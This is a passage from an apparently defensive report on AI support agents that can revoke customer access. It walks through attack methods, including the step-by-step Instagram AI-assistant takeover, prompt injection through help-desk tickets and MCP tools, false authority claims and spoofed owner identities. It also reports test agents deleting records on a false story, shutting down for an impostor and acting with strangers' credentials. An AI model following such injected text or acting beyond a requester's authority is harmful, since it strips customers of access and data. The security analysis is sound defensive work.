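Alder's employee might have committed a crime. In the Amazon case, the charges included conspiracy to access a protected computer without authorization, but the reported convictions rest on other offences. Nuhanovic received 20 months in prison after pleading guilty to a tax offence and to conspiracy to violate the Travel Act, a federal law that prosecutors used here against commercial bribery. Joseph Nilsen received 18 months for similar offences and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). Defendants who had attacked other sellers received heavier prison sentences, according to the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention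 and fine*.

Those convictions therefore don't settle whether persuading someone with valid access counts as unauthorized access. Alder bribed nobody, and its employee used her own login. A different part of the same US computer-crime law seems to fit better. It covers anyone who knowingly sends information or a command to a computer and, by doing so, intentionally causes damage without authorization. It counts loss of availability as damage. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, so an employee who typed Birch's name by mistake would not be guilty.

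Birch could also sue Alder for interfering with its contract with the vendor. Google made a similar claim in the copyright case because the false notices had disrupted its contracts with advertisers. It also relied on section 512(f) of the copyright law, which makes people liable for damages caused by their knowingly false claims of infringement. That section would help Birch only if Alder's ticket were a copyright notice, and Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) complains that the section has "no real teeth".

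Google won *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024) by default in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The order permanently bars the two men from filing false notices or opening Google accounts, but it awards no damages. Google had stopped asking for money by then, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. Birch would have better prospects against a local competitor with a known address, if it could prove that Alder's ticket caused the revocation.

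Birch would mainly rely on its contract with the vendor. The vendor promised a service, and its agent withdrew that service using the vendor's own credential. The vendor is unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot had given a customer. The amount Birch could recover is a harder problem, since software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, for example at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If Birch pays $100 a month, such a cap would be $1,200, about a tenth of the $12,325 in the estimate. Some legal systems set aside caps in cases of gross negligence, and Birch could argue that giving an agent power over every tenant without checking each call qualifies.

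The European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 gives some suspended businesses a right to an explanation. It applies to marketplaces, app stores and similar services through which businesses reach consumers. Platforms must normally explain a suspension by the time it takes effect and give 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether. Larger platforms must also run an internal complaints system.

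The future of these duties is uncertain. The European Commission has proposed repealing the regulation, although Göhsl (2026) points out that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, relies on its definitions. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position would repeal parts of the regulation (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). Negotiations with the European Parliament start only when its members have agreed a position too (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the Council's decision left the existing duties in force.

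Birch probably can't use the regulation, because it doesn't sell to consumers through its invoicing software. The EU's Digital Services Act is broader and requires companies that store customers' content to give reasons when they suspend an account over content that is illegal or against their terms. That would probably cover a suspension based on Alder's false report of fraudulent invoices. The Act fits less well if the agent disabled a login as a "duplicate account", because the vendor may not realise that it has penalised anyone. Any reasons the vendor sent would be based on Alder's ticket, but they would at least alert Birch's administrator if they went to an address she could still open.

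## Who may order a customer's access revoked

Birch's case against Alder or the vendor would depend partly on whether the person behind the ticket had any right to order the revocation. The vendor needs to know this before its agent acts. Tenant authority is the verified right of a person or role to order changes to a particular tenant's resources.

### What the vendor has to record

People at the same company have different amounts of authority. At Birch, any employee may end her own sessions. The administrator may also disable other users and cancel API keys. The bookkeeper may cancel the subscription's renewal but may not disable anyone. Only the owner may remove the administrator or delete the workspace. No one at Birch has any authority over Alder's account.

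Siu and colleagues' definition of a confused deputy uses pairs of user and target, which is too coarse here, because the bookkeeper has a right to reach Birch's account without a right to close it. An order has to match an entry with at least three parts:

`(person, action, tenant) ∈ A`

Here A is the vendor's list of permitted orders. The order from Alder's employee fails because no entry in the list allows her to remove an administrator at Birch. A vendor can store the list as two tables, one recording each person's role at each tenant and the other recording the actions each role permits. Each entry in the first table also needs a record of who granted the role and, when the person leaves, an end date.

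The entries that list who may order a revocation can be kept in the vendor's account database or in the login service that a customer runs for its own staff. The software should look up the entry when the order arrives, and a ticket should not be able to change it. An email signature that reads "Managing Director" is no substitute because the requester wrote it, and neither is a note from an earlier support conversation, which the requester may have influenced.

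Anyone who can edit the list of people allowed to order a revocation can add herself to it. Suppose the agent grants Alder's request to add an Alder employee as a second administrator of Birch's account. Alder's next ticket, sent by that employee, asks the agent to remove the original administrator, and it passes every check because she is now on the list. Adding an administrator or changing a registered email address therefore needs a check at least as strict as the one for the revocations it makes possible.

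### Three questions about one ticket

A ticket that asks for a revocation raises three separate questions:

1. Identity: is the sender who they claim to be?
2. Membership: do they belong to the tenant that the order affects?
3. Role: does their role at that tenant allow this action?

Alder's employee logged in as herself, so she passes the identity check but fails the membership check. A trainee at Birch who asks the agent to remove the administrator passes both of those checks but fails the role check.

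Someone who pretends to be Birch's administrator fails only the identity check. If the vendor misses the impersonation, the other checks won't stop the request, because the software looks up the real administrator's membership and role and finds both in order.

An emailed code can confirm a requester's identity, but only if the vendor sends it to an address already on file for that customer. An Instagram support tool failed to do this in 2026, and thousands of people may have lost control of their accounts.

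### The Instagram takeovers

In March, Meta (2026) announced a worldwide rollout of an AI support assistant that could answer questions and act on requests, including password resets. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to some people who could not log in. These customers are the hardest to identify because they can't prove who they are in the usual way.

The attackers posed as such customers. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, described a video of the method that pro-Iran hackers had posted on the messaging service Telegram. The steps were as follows:

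1. The attacker used a VPN, which makes an internet connection appear to come from somewhere else, to seem to be near the owner's home town.
2. He requested a password reset for the owner's account and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. He asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which was his own.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and he typed the code into the chat.
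5. The assistant let him choose a new password, which locked the owner out.

The code proved only that the attacker could read his own email.

The attacks had probably gone on for weeks before they became news. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to Sunday, 31 May. That weekend, instructions spread on Telegram, and attackers defaced the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member and took accounts with very short usernames, which collectors buy for large sums. On Monday, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story, and a Meta spokesman said the company had fixed the problem. On Tuesday, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, more users reported losing their accounts and people on Telegram claimed the method still worked.

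Meta explained the failure on 5 June in a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026). Because of a bug in "a separate code path", the system did not properly check that the address the requester gave matched the one on the account, and it sent password reset links to strangers' addresses instead of rejecting the requests. The attackers could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers bypassed this protection, but according to KrebsOnSecurity, the hackers said their method failed against it.

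Meta wrote that on the day it discovered the attacks, it switched off the tool and cancelled the reset links that the faulty path had produced. It also required a security check on every potentially affected account before anyone could use it, which briefly locked out owners as well as attackers. Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

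Maine lists 20,225 people as affected. This is more likely a maximum than the minimum reported in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. In its letter, Meta calls the Nebraska figure of 37 an upper bound, because some of the people who reset their passwords through the tool may have been the real owners.

Some owners got their accounts back quickly. The security researcher Jane Wong, a former Meta employee, told Reuters that it took her five to ten minutes. Others told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

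These were account takeovers, and the owners lost access as a side effect. No report describes anyone using the assistant only to disable a stranger's account. Still, like Alder, the attackers got a company's own support system to change accounts they had no authority over.

### Prompt injection or a missing check

Many reports, including one in the Indian Express (2026), blamed prompt injection, as did experts consulted for Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*. In the same article, Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift blamed the system's design, saying that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Willison (2026), who coined the term prompt injection, thought the case hardly qualified as one. He advised against connecting a support bot to account recovery in a way that lets a single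 request take over an account.

The missing check explains more of the evidence than prompt injection does. The published video shows a short, polite request for ordinary account recovery, but for someone else's account. The attacker used no hidden text and did not try to override the assistant's instructions. A broad definition of prompt injection would cover this request, since the attacker's text led the model to do what he wanted, but it would also cover any customer's successful request.

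Meta has a reason to prefer this diagnosis, because a bug in ordinary code is less embarrassing than an assistant that strangers can talk into anything. The letter's claim that the tool "functioned as intended" is also too favorable, since the tool gave accounts to strangers. But the central claim, that the system did not properly compare the two addresses, fits the attackers' own video.

If the model was at fault, Meta should train it to recognise suspicious requests. That would be hard, because an honest owner who has lost access to an old mailbox would write almost the same message as the attacker. If the check was at fault, the software should compare the new address with the one on file, which stops the attack however the attacker words the request. The comparison also turns away the honest owner, who then needs another way to prove their identity.

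Schneier (2026) was more pessimistic in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*. He wrote that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that there are many others and "they cannot be blocked as a class". He concluded that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. He is right about tactics that persuade the model, because nobody can list them all in advance, but checks outside the model don't need such a list. One reader commented on his post that the system behind the chatbot should send reset emails only to addresses the owner had already registered.

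Schneier's warning applies to any decision a vendor leaves to the model. The Decoder cited a report by the security blog The CyberSec Guru about a second method that was still unpatched. Attackers reportedly got the assistant to enter a supposed development mode and gave it invented evidence that the account needed rescuing. If the report is accurate, this was prompt injection in the usual sense, and it worked because the system let the model judge the evidence.

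Checks outside the model can also fail. According to the same blog, some attackers got past an automated identity check with selfie videos they generated from the owner's public photos.

Human support staff make similar mistakes, although The Next Web wrote that a human agent would have verified the caller. In 2025, attackers got into the British retailer Marks & Spencer by impersonating an employee and persuading its help desk, through a contractor, to reset the employee's credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the retailer suspended online clothing and home orders for 46 days and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. Those attackers wanted access, but the book's two remedies also apply to revocation. Staff should verify callers without relying on facts an attacker can look up, and the help desk that takes a request should not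 also be able to grant it.

### How little a sender's name proves

The Instagram attackers at least had to answer a code. On some support systems, anyone can open a ticket in another person's name.

In October 2025, Krebs received thousands of emails within a few hours from companies that use Zendesk, including Discord, NordVPN and The Washington Post. The abusers had opened tickets under his email address, and each company's system automatically replied to him (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Zendesk confirmed that some of its customers accept tickets from anonymous users, who can enter any email address. It recommends accepting tickets only from verified users, but leaves the choice to the customer. Zendesk's rate limits on new tickets did not prevent the flood.

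The abusers used this setting to harass people, and the report mentions no attempt to change anyone's account. But if Birch's vendor used the same setting, Alder could open a ticket that appears to come from Birch's administrator. Preventing the model from changing the account field, as Pylon does, would not help if the software filled in that field from the sender's address, because the software would attach Alder's ticket to Birch's account. If the vendor sends automatic replies, the real administrator would get a message about a ticket she never wrote. That might alert her, but it would not ask for her approval.

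An agent may also check a name in one place and accept it unchecked in another. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break AI agents that had their own email accounts and servers. One agent, Ash, took instructions from its owner, Chris, on the chat service Discord. A researcher kept asking Ash for other users' private information, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed his display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that his user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes, was not the owner's, and refused again.

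The researcher next opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted him as the owner based on his name and tone. It agreed to a request to shut down and deleted the files that held its memory and settings. The researcher also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access to it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions so it can check the ID in every channel. They note that this works only on Discord and gets harder when an agent also uses services without such an ID. Even on Discord, the model would have to compare the IDs correctly each time. A program that compared them before any privileged command ran would apply the same rule in both channels. A vendor that checks customers' logins in its chat window but trusts the sender's address on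 an email has the same gap the researcher exploited.

This was one test on one agent, so it can't show how often such tricks succeed, and the attack targeted the agent's owner, not another customer. In another test, Ash did remove people's access, expelling them from a Discord server after a researcher added a list of banned members to a document that Ash used for guidance. This is a case of instructions hidden in content.

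### Hard cases

Alder and Birch have no relationship with each other, so it is easy to decide who has authority over Birch. The vendor's other customers may have more complicated relationships. The table shows who has authority in six invented cases, based on the definition of tenant authority above.

| Case | Who may order the revocation | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| A reseller that manages many customers | The reseller, for the actions each customer has delegated | A delegation that the customer has accepted |
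| A parent company | Anyone at the parent who has a suitable role at the subsidiary | The subsidiary's list of members and roles, or a contract that gives the parent control of the workspace |
| An administrator who has left | The remaining administrators or the owner | The current list of members, or the contract and the company register if the list is out of date |
| A guest in two workspaces | The guest, only where her role allows it | Her membership entry for the workspace concerned |
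| Two founders in dispute | Both, until the company or a court decides between them | The list of owners, then a valid company resolution or a judgment |
| A court order | The court, within its powers | The order itself, once the vendor has confirmed it with the court |

Suppose a reseller called Quill manages accounts for forty caterers, including Birch. Its technician doesn't belong to Birch, so a strict reading of the membership question would reject him. The question should be whether a record links him to Birch and covers this action. His links to the other 39 caterers are irrelevant. If Quill also pays the vendor for Birch's subscription, it can stop paying for the next period, but paying doesn't entitle it to delete Birch's records. Birch may still have a contract that forbids Quill from cancelling, and the vendor has probably never seen that contract.

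A company that buys Birch isn't automatically added to the vendor's list. Until Birch registers one of the parent's staff as an administrator, the vendor has nothing to check a request from the parent against. A newspaper report of the sale isn't enough, because Alder could read it too and pose as the parent. If the parent later sells Birch, Birch has to remove those administrators, or the former owner can still have Birch's access revoked.

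The departed administrator is a harder case because the record may be wrong. Suppose Birch dismisses its administrator and forgets to close her login. She goes to work for Alder and uses the old login to ask for the removal of every Birch user. She passes all three checks, although she no longer has any authority. The vendor could limit the damage by requiring a second administrator to approve mass removals.

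If she was Birch's only administrator, Birch's owner may have to write from a private address to ask the vendor to remove her, and his ticket will look much like one that Alder could forge. A member of the vendor's staff should then check who signed the contract, who pays the bills and whom the company register lists as a director. The company register is often public, so knowing what is in it doesn't prove that the sender is the director.

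A freelance bookkeeper might use one login as an administrator at Alder and a guest at Birch. She is correctly identified and belongs to both workspaces, so only the role check can protect Birch. If the software records her administrator role on her user account instead of on her Alder membership, it will let her remove Birch's users. She may still leave Birch's workspace at any time, because that ends only her own access.

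If Birch has two founders who have fallen out, each may ask the vendor to remove the other. Both are registered owners and pass every check, so an agent that follows the rules will grant whichever request arrives first. The vendor should refuse both removals until it sees a valid company resolution or a judgment. In the meantime, one founder may be deleting the other's quotes, a risk the vendor can reduce by blocking permanent deletion for both of them. The founders could also have agreed in advance that removing an owner needs the approval of a named third person, such as their accountant.

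A court can order the vendor to suspend Birch's workspace even if everyone at Birch objects. But a PDF of an order attached to a ticket proves very little, because Alder could have made it. The agent should pass the ticket to the vendor's legal staff, who can contact the court using details they have looked up themselves. They also need to check whom the order binds and what it covers. For example, an order that freezes Birch's bank account does not tell the vendor to disable Birch's logins.

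## What the text of a ticket may do

A forged court order has no legal force, but the agent reads it before any lawyer does and may suspend Birch's workspace if it takes the order for genuine. The forgery would then have content authority, which is the influence a text gains over the agent through what it says, whoever wrote it. Alder can't create the entry in the vendor's records that tenant authority depends on, but content authority requires only persuasive writing, and Alder can produce as much of that as it likes.

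A vendor can limit what a ticket may influence, but it can't remove content authority entirely, because an agent that ignored its tickets would be useless.

### Instruction, evidence and data

An agent can treat a text as an instruction to obey, as evidence to weigh or as data to process. Take the sentence "Please remove Dana's login, she left on Friday":

- If Birch's administrator sends it after logging in, it is an instruction, and the agent should remove the login.
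- If Birch's bookkeeper sends it, it is evidence. She may not disable anyone, but she probably knows who has left, so the agent should pass her message to the administrator.
- If a Birch employee pastes it into a ticket and asks for a Spanish translation, it is data. The agent should translate it and leave Dana's login alone.

The wording is the same each time, so the agent can't work out the text's role from the wording. The role depends on who sent the text, what that person has the authority to order, and what they want the agent to do with it.

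*PROVISO* (2026), a proposed method for screening an agent's actions, similarly gives authority only to the user's initial request and treats tool results and earlier history as untrusted evidence. Untrusted text may still supply data for an authorised request, as when a customer asks for a refund and the order number is in a forwarded email. The method checks whether the initial request would still justify an action, with the same arguments, if the untrusted instructions were removed.

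Asking that question exposes the PDF that Alder hid in Birch's ticket, because a Birch employee's query about a quote gives no reason on its own to disable the administrator. The question does not expose the ticket that Alder sends under its own name, because the initial request is itself the attack. A personal assistant can reasonably treat its user as the source of authority, but a support agent's users are mostly strangers to one another, and each has authority over one tenant at most. The agent should treat their requests as instructions only as far as the vendor's list of permitted orders allows.

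### Why the model receives all three together

An ordinary web form keeps data separate from instructions. If someone types "delete all accounts" into the company name field, a properly written program stores that text as the company name. A language model receives everything in its context, from the vendor's instructions to the ticket's attachments, as one sequence of text with no separate fields.

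Vendors can add labels, such as a line that marks where the customer's message begins. But these labels are more text in the same sequence, and training makes the model likely to follow them but does not guarantee it. Supabase, a database provider, tried wrapping database results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, and experimented with models that look for dangerous content. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it.

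Models also respond only weakly to information about where a text came from. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, gave several models 450 controlled tasks and changed only whether a statement came from a trusted or an untrusted source. Even in the group of cases where the source mattered most, changing it altered the model's action only 5.4% of the time. The researchers found that untrusted evidence still influenced what the models did, so the low figure does not mean that the models ignored the statement whatever its source.

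Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data wouldn't show an agent whether the claims in a ticket are true. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The mention of approval isn't an instruction, so a filter for hidden instructions wouldn't catch it. The refund depends on whether the department head really approved it, which the email can't prove.

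### A plausible reason

In the worked example, Alder's employee makes this kind of claim in her ticket. She says that Birch's administrator is a duplicate account and that removing it would fix a billing problem. The vendor's mistake is to skip the membership check, which would show that she has no role at Birch. With that check in place, it would not matter how good her reason was.

A vendor that relies on spotting suspicious tickets will do badly against these attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differed in one clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had not granted. They then tested whether two filters made by Meta could tell the versions apart. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was hard because the filters saw only the email and not what the user had allowed. A filter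 that reads tickets without consulting the vendor's records has the same handicap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Alder's employee can also put a genuine request beside the false one. If she asks for a copy of Alder's own invoice and, in the same message, for the removal of a "duplicate" user, the agent may be more likely to approve the removal because she is entitled to the invoice. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that when one message contained several requests or disclosures, permission for one spread to another in up to 65% of cases. They tested the flow of information, not the removal of access.

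Accepting only identifiers from the vendor's own database would not catch the attack in the worked example, because the agent looks up the administrator's user ID in the vendor's directory. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this problem by tracking which texts influenced the choice of a value as well as where the value came from. It uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where a text that should serve as evidence ends up selecting or approving an action. For instance, an agent may use the log of a failed software test to find which file broke, but the log should not determine which administrative tool the agent runs.

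### Orders that claim to come from the vendor

Alder can also pose as the vendor's security team and order the agent to suspend Birch. This differs from posing as Birch's administrator because the security team appears to have authority over every tenant. The vendor's own staff log in to an internal console, and a message in the customer queue can't come from that console, whatever name it is signed with. The vendor fails to check which channel the message came through.

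*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark of customers who try to profit from customer-service agents, has a category for senders who claim a privileged role. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) set an automated researcher to find weaknesses in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both running on other companies' models. It confirmed 117 weaknesses, and the largest group, with 29, consisted of false claims of authorisation. The system's explanations of the weaknesses in that group also failed most often when it retested them. Many attempts that only asserted a rank or a past approval had no effect, but attacks did better when the agent could not finish its task without dealing with the false claim.

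The researchers then made the software require an authorisation supplied by the operator before any privileged change. They report that attacks based on claimed authorisation, which had succeeded in 12 of 18 attempts, now succeeded in 5. Eighteen attempts are too few to measure the benefit precisely, and this version of the check still let some attacks through.

The agent may still follow decisions that reach it through a tool if the vendor has arranged this beforehand. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of which instructions models prioritize, separates two cases that look alike to the model. A company can tell its agent to obey an authenticated program that checks permissions, but a supposed decision in a document gains no authority by appearing in a tool's output. Similarly, in Santos-Grueiro's system, an attacker may describe an emergency exception, but the description changes nothing unless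 a trusted record grants the exception.

### Tickets that wait for a more privileged reader

A careful vendor may give the agent that answers customers very little power, but Alder's ticket can still sit in the queue until an employee opens it with an assistant that has more.

Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, demonstrated this on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. The three work for the security company Cato Networks. Atlassian had just released a connection that lets AI models work in its products through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools. The attack had four steps:

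1. An outsider filed a support ticket with instructions in it.
2. A support engineer later handled the ticket with the help of an AI model connected to Jira.
3. The model followed the instructions, using the engineer's permissions.
4. It copied internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

The outsider never used the AI connection directly. Cato sells a product that can block or flag such tool calls, so it benefits from alarm about them, but the steps don't depend on its product. Willison could not tell whether Atlassian had responded with a fix.

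The Cato researchers also described, but did not demonstrate, a slower attack that works even if nobody is watching the ticket when the attack begins. An attacker takes over the email account of a company's business partner and files a feature request containing hidden instructions. When a product manager later answers it with an AI template, the instructions make the AI post a link under every open issue. The next day an engineer clicks the link, which infects their computer with malware.

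In a second demonstration that summer, a developer asked the coding tool Cursor to list the latest support tickets from a Supabase database, using a login that could read every table. One customer's ticket contained instructions to copy secret tokens from another table into the ticket. Willison (2025) reported the work, by General Analysis, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. Supabase accepted that the attack was possible but knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It objected to the claim that the connection "bypasses" row-level security, since the database still enforced it. The objection is technically fair, but row-level security did not protect the data in the demonstration because the login was exempt from it.

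Both demonstrations stole data without removing anyone's access. Willison describes such thefts as combining access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send the data out. A revocation attack needs only the hostile text and a tool that removes access, because Alder doesn't need anything back. Supabase's read-only mode would prevent the revocation, but it would also prevent the agent from removing a user at a customer's legitimate request.

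Under Santos-Grueiro's rule, a copied ticket body stays untrusted, so the missing safeguard is a fresh check whenever another agent or tool reads it. This matters when a support agent correctly escalates. Suppose the agent refuses Alder's request and forwards the ticket to an employee whose own assistant may act on all tenants. If the employee asks the assistant to "sort this out", the ticket has reached an agent with more power than the one that refused the request. The assistant should work under Alder's scope while it handles Alder's ticket, even if the employee has wider permissions.

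Some attackers already write instructions aimed at AI support agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examined instructions hidden in real web pages. Most targeted programs that collect web content, but those that tried to steal data or run commands mainly targeted support agents. An agent that follows a link in a ticket could encounter such instructions.

### A removal that looks protective

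Alder may do better by giving the agent a reason to think the removal protects someone. In the closest published example, Mao and colleagues tested an agent on a simulated company's sales records. A message that appeared to come from a company administrator claimed that a technical fault had corrupted certain entries, which were the most valuable ones. The agent looked up the entries and deleted three, after repeating the false story as if it were its own finding. It then announced the clean-up to colleagues. The company lost $1 million in potential sales.

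The automated researcher had written down in advance that its prediction would be wrong if the agent checked who owned the records, when they were created or how they had changed. The prediction would also be wrong if the agent asked a person to confirm an irreversible deletion or suggested correcting the amounts. The agent did none of these. In a later test, a similar story led it to delete every customer account in one industry. The records belonged to one company, so there was no tenant boundary to cross, and the tests don't show how the agent would treat a request about another company's customers.

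Official-looking material can make such a story more convincing. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) asked 12 leading models questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as whether an asset's price would rise. The models committed to an answer 6.5% of the time, but 54% of the time when the question came with an authoritative-looking panel of indicators. Invented figures had as much effect as factual ones. The study tested forecasts rather than account changes, but a table of "suspicious logins" attached to Alder's ticket could sway a support agent in the same way.

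Birch's vendor could have the agent compare the table with the real login records, which would expose a crude forgery. But Alder could first enter a string of wrong passwords for Birch's administrator, so that the vendor's own records contain suspicious activity. Because the attacker may have created the evidence, checking it can't replace checking whether the requester is allowed to order the removal.

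Mao and colleagues changed their software so that a harmless stated purpose no longer counted as permission for a sensitive operation. They report that attacks using such a purpose as cover succeeded in 119 of 158 attempts before the change and in 47 after it. The attempts targeted coding agents, and none concerned a customer's access.

### Another customer's details in the agent's memory

Text can also determine which customer is harmed when nobody intends harm. Some agents keep notes from earlier sessions and search them when a new request comes in. If the notes for all customers are stored together, a note from Birch's ticket may turn up while the agent is helping Alder.

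*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. A shared store held 763 past logins. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the search brought up another user's login. The agents rarely used it. For example, in two runs of 60 tasks, DeepSeek acted in a stranger's account in 0 and 3 tasks.

The danger rose sharply when the memory lacked the user's login and presented one stranger's login as the user's. Seven models each used the stranger's login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed the stranger's account in 4 to 15 of those runs. In one run, an agent bought the requested earbuds with the stranger's saved card and passed every test of task completion. The researchers designed this setup to provoke the error, so the figures don't estimate how often it happens in practice.

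Writing the owner's name beside each login cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. But when the stranger's login was wrongly labelled as the user's own, agents often misused it again. An unverified claim in the prompt could also direct the agent to a particular person's account. Two models acted in that account in 9 and 8 of 10 runs, compared with none without the claim. So and colleagues recommend taking the owner's name from an authenticated session and also keeping a separate store for each user, the only measure that kept strangers' logins out of the search results altogether.

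The study involved logins and ordinary app tasks, and no agent removed anyone's access. In a support system, the stray note would more likely hold a workspace ID. If Alder asks the agent to close "our old test workspace" and the only ID in its memory is Birch's, the agent may close Birch's workspace if the vendor has failed to check that the ID belongs to the requester's tenant. Customers' data does get mixed up in real products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* reported that the work-management company Asana announced in June 2025 that a bug in its own MCP connection had exposed customers' data to other organisations.

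### Reports from outsiders

A simple rule that outsiders may never affect Birch's access would sometimes be wrong. A security researcher may find Birch's API key on a public website, or someone may receive a fraudulent invoice from Birch's account. The vendor needs to hear from both.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can handle such messages perfectly. An attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true. The agent can't tell that claim from a true one, and a vendor that rejects all such claims rejects the true ones too. Their argument is convincing for an agent that has to decide from the text alone, but it is less of an obstacle for a vendor that can check whether the claim is true.

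The vendor can let an outsider's text open an investigation and serve as evidence, but not authorise the result. Someone with authority over Birch's account, either Birch's administrator or the vendor acting under its contract, should make the decision based on at least one fact that the reporter could not have made up.

For the leaked key, this can be quick:

1. The agent files the report and hands the supposed key to a separate program.
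2. The program checks whether it is a working key and which tenant owns it.
3. If it works, the vendor follows a rule it set beforehand, for example to cancel any key that has appeared in public and tell the owner's administrator.

Santos-Grueiro calls the hand-over in the first step a typed release. Trusted code takes one narrow value from an untrusted text, validates it and allows it to be used for one purpose. Nothing else in the message has any effect, including a sentence asking the vendor to close Birch's workspace as well.

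A working key is good evidence whatever the reporter's motives, because it shows that somebody outside the vendor has the key. Alder might find an exposed key and wait until the day of the bid to report it. That would be spiteful, but the vendor would still be right to cancel the key under its own rule. The evidence is weaker if the key has not appeared in public, since Birch may have given it to a contractor. In that case, the vendor should ask Birch's administrator before canceling it.

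The fraudulent invoice is harder because no program can confirm it. A staff member has to compare the invoice with Birch's records and ask Birch for its side. Google's copyright process went wrong at this step because the senders could invent everything it checked.

The investigator also needs independent evidence. If the vendor asks the same agent whether the report seems true, the outcome still depends on Alder's text. Asking a second agent that reads only the first agent's summary is little better, because the summary restates Alder's claims. The first agent can still collect login records and draft questions for Birch, as long as the person who decides can see which claims came only from Alder.

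### The cost of waiting

The obvious objection is that while the vendor tries to reach Birch's administrator, someone with a stolen login may be copying client records or sending invoices with a different bank account on them.

The earlier cost estimate for Birch shows how strong the objection is. Suppose a report claims that a thief is inside Birch's workspace, and that two hours of theft would cost $5,000. A two-hour suspension costs Birch `C`, whether or not the report is true. If `p` is the chance that it is true and `L` is the loss from theft, suspending at once saves money when:

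`p × L > C`

On a quiet day `C` is $325, so the vendor should suspend if the report has more than a 6.5% chance of being true. Few vendors could be confident enough to rule out a well-written report at that threshold. This makes the policy dangerous, because Alder only has to persuade the vendor that there is about one chance in fifteen. On the day of the bid, `C` is $12,325, and suspension would cost Birch more than the theft even if the report were certainly true. Birch and Alder both know about the deadline, but the vendor doesn't.

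The vendor should therefore ask Birch, and meanwhile do whatever disrupts Birch least. A program can check a reported key within seconds, so the objection hardly applies to keys. For a stolen login, the vendor can start by ending the user's sessions. A thief who has the password can log in again, so the vendor may also hold changes to bank details until the administrator replies.

Some thefts will still succeed during the wait, especially at night when nobody at Birch answers. If the danger seems too great, the vendor's on-call staff could impose a brief emergency suspension on the vendor's own authority, provided they can lift it as quickly as they imposed it.

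## How often models refuse

If the model reliably refused Alder's unauthorized requests to remove people at Birch, the vendor could do without many of these checks. Models usually refuse such requests when the attacker words them bluntly, but in published tests some of the same models granted most of them after the attacker had refined the wording.

### Attempts and completed changes

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If Alder sent 200 tickets and 30 of them led the agent to disable Birch's administrator, the rate would be 15%.

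The figure needs a baseline, because a model sometimes does what an attacker wants without an attack. In *LongPIBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 met the attacker's goal in 5% of cases when screening résumés with no injected text. A plain injected instruction raised this to 18%, and text that claimed authority raised it to 98%.

Studies also differ in whether they count attempts, in which the model writes the forbidden tool call, or only completed changes. In the worked example, the model attempts the revocation when it writes the call to `revoke_access`, but Birch loses access only when the account system carries out the call. A vendor with per-call authorization could have a high attempt rate and no completed revocations.

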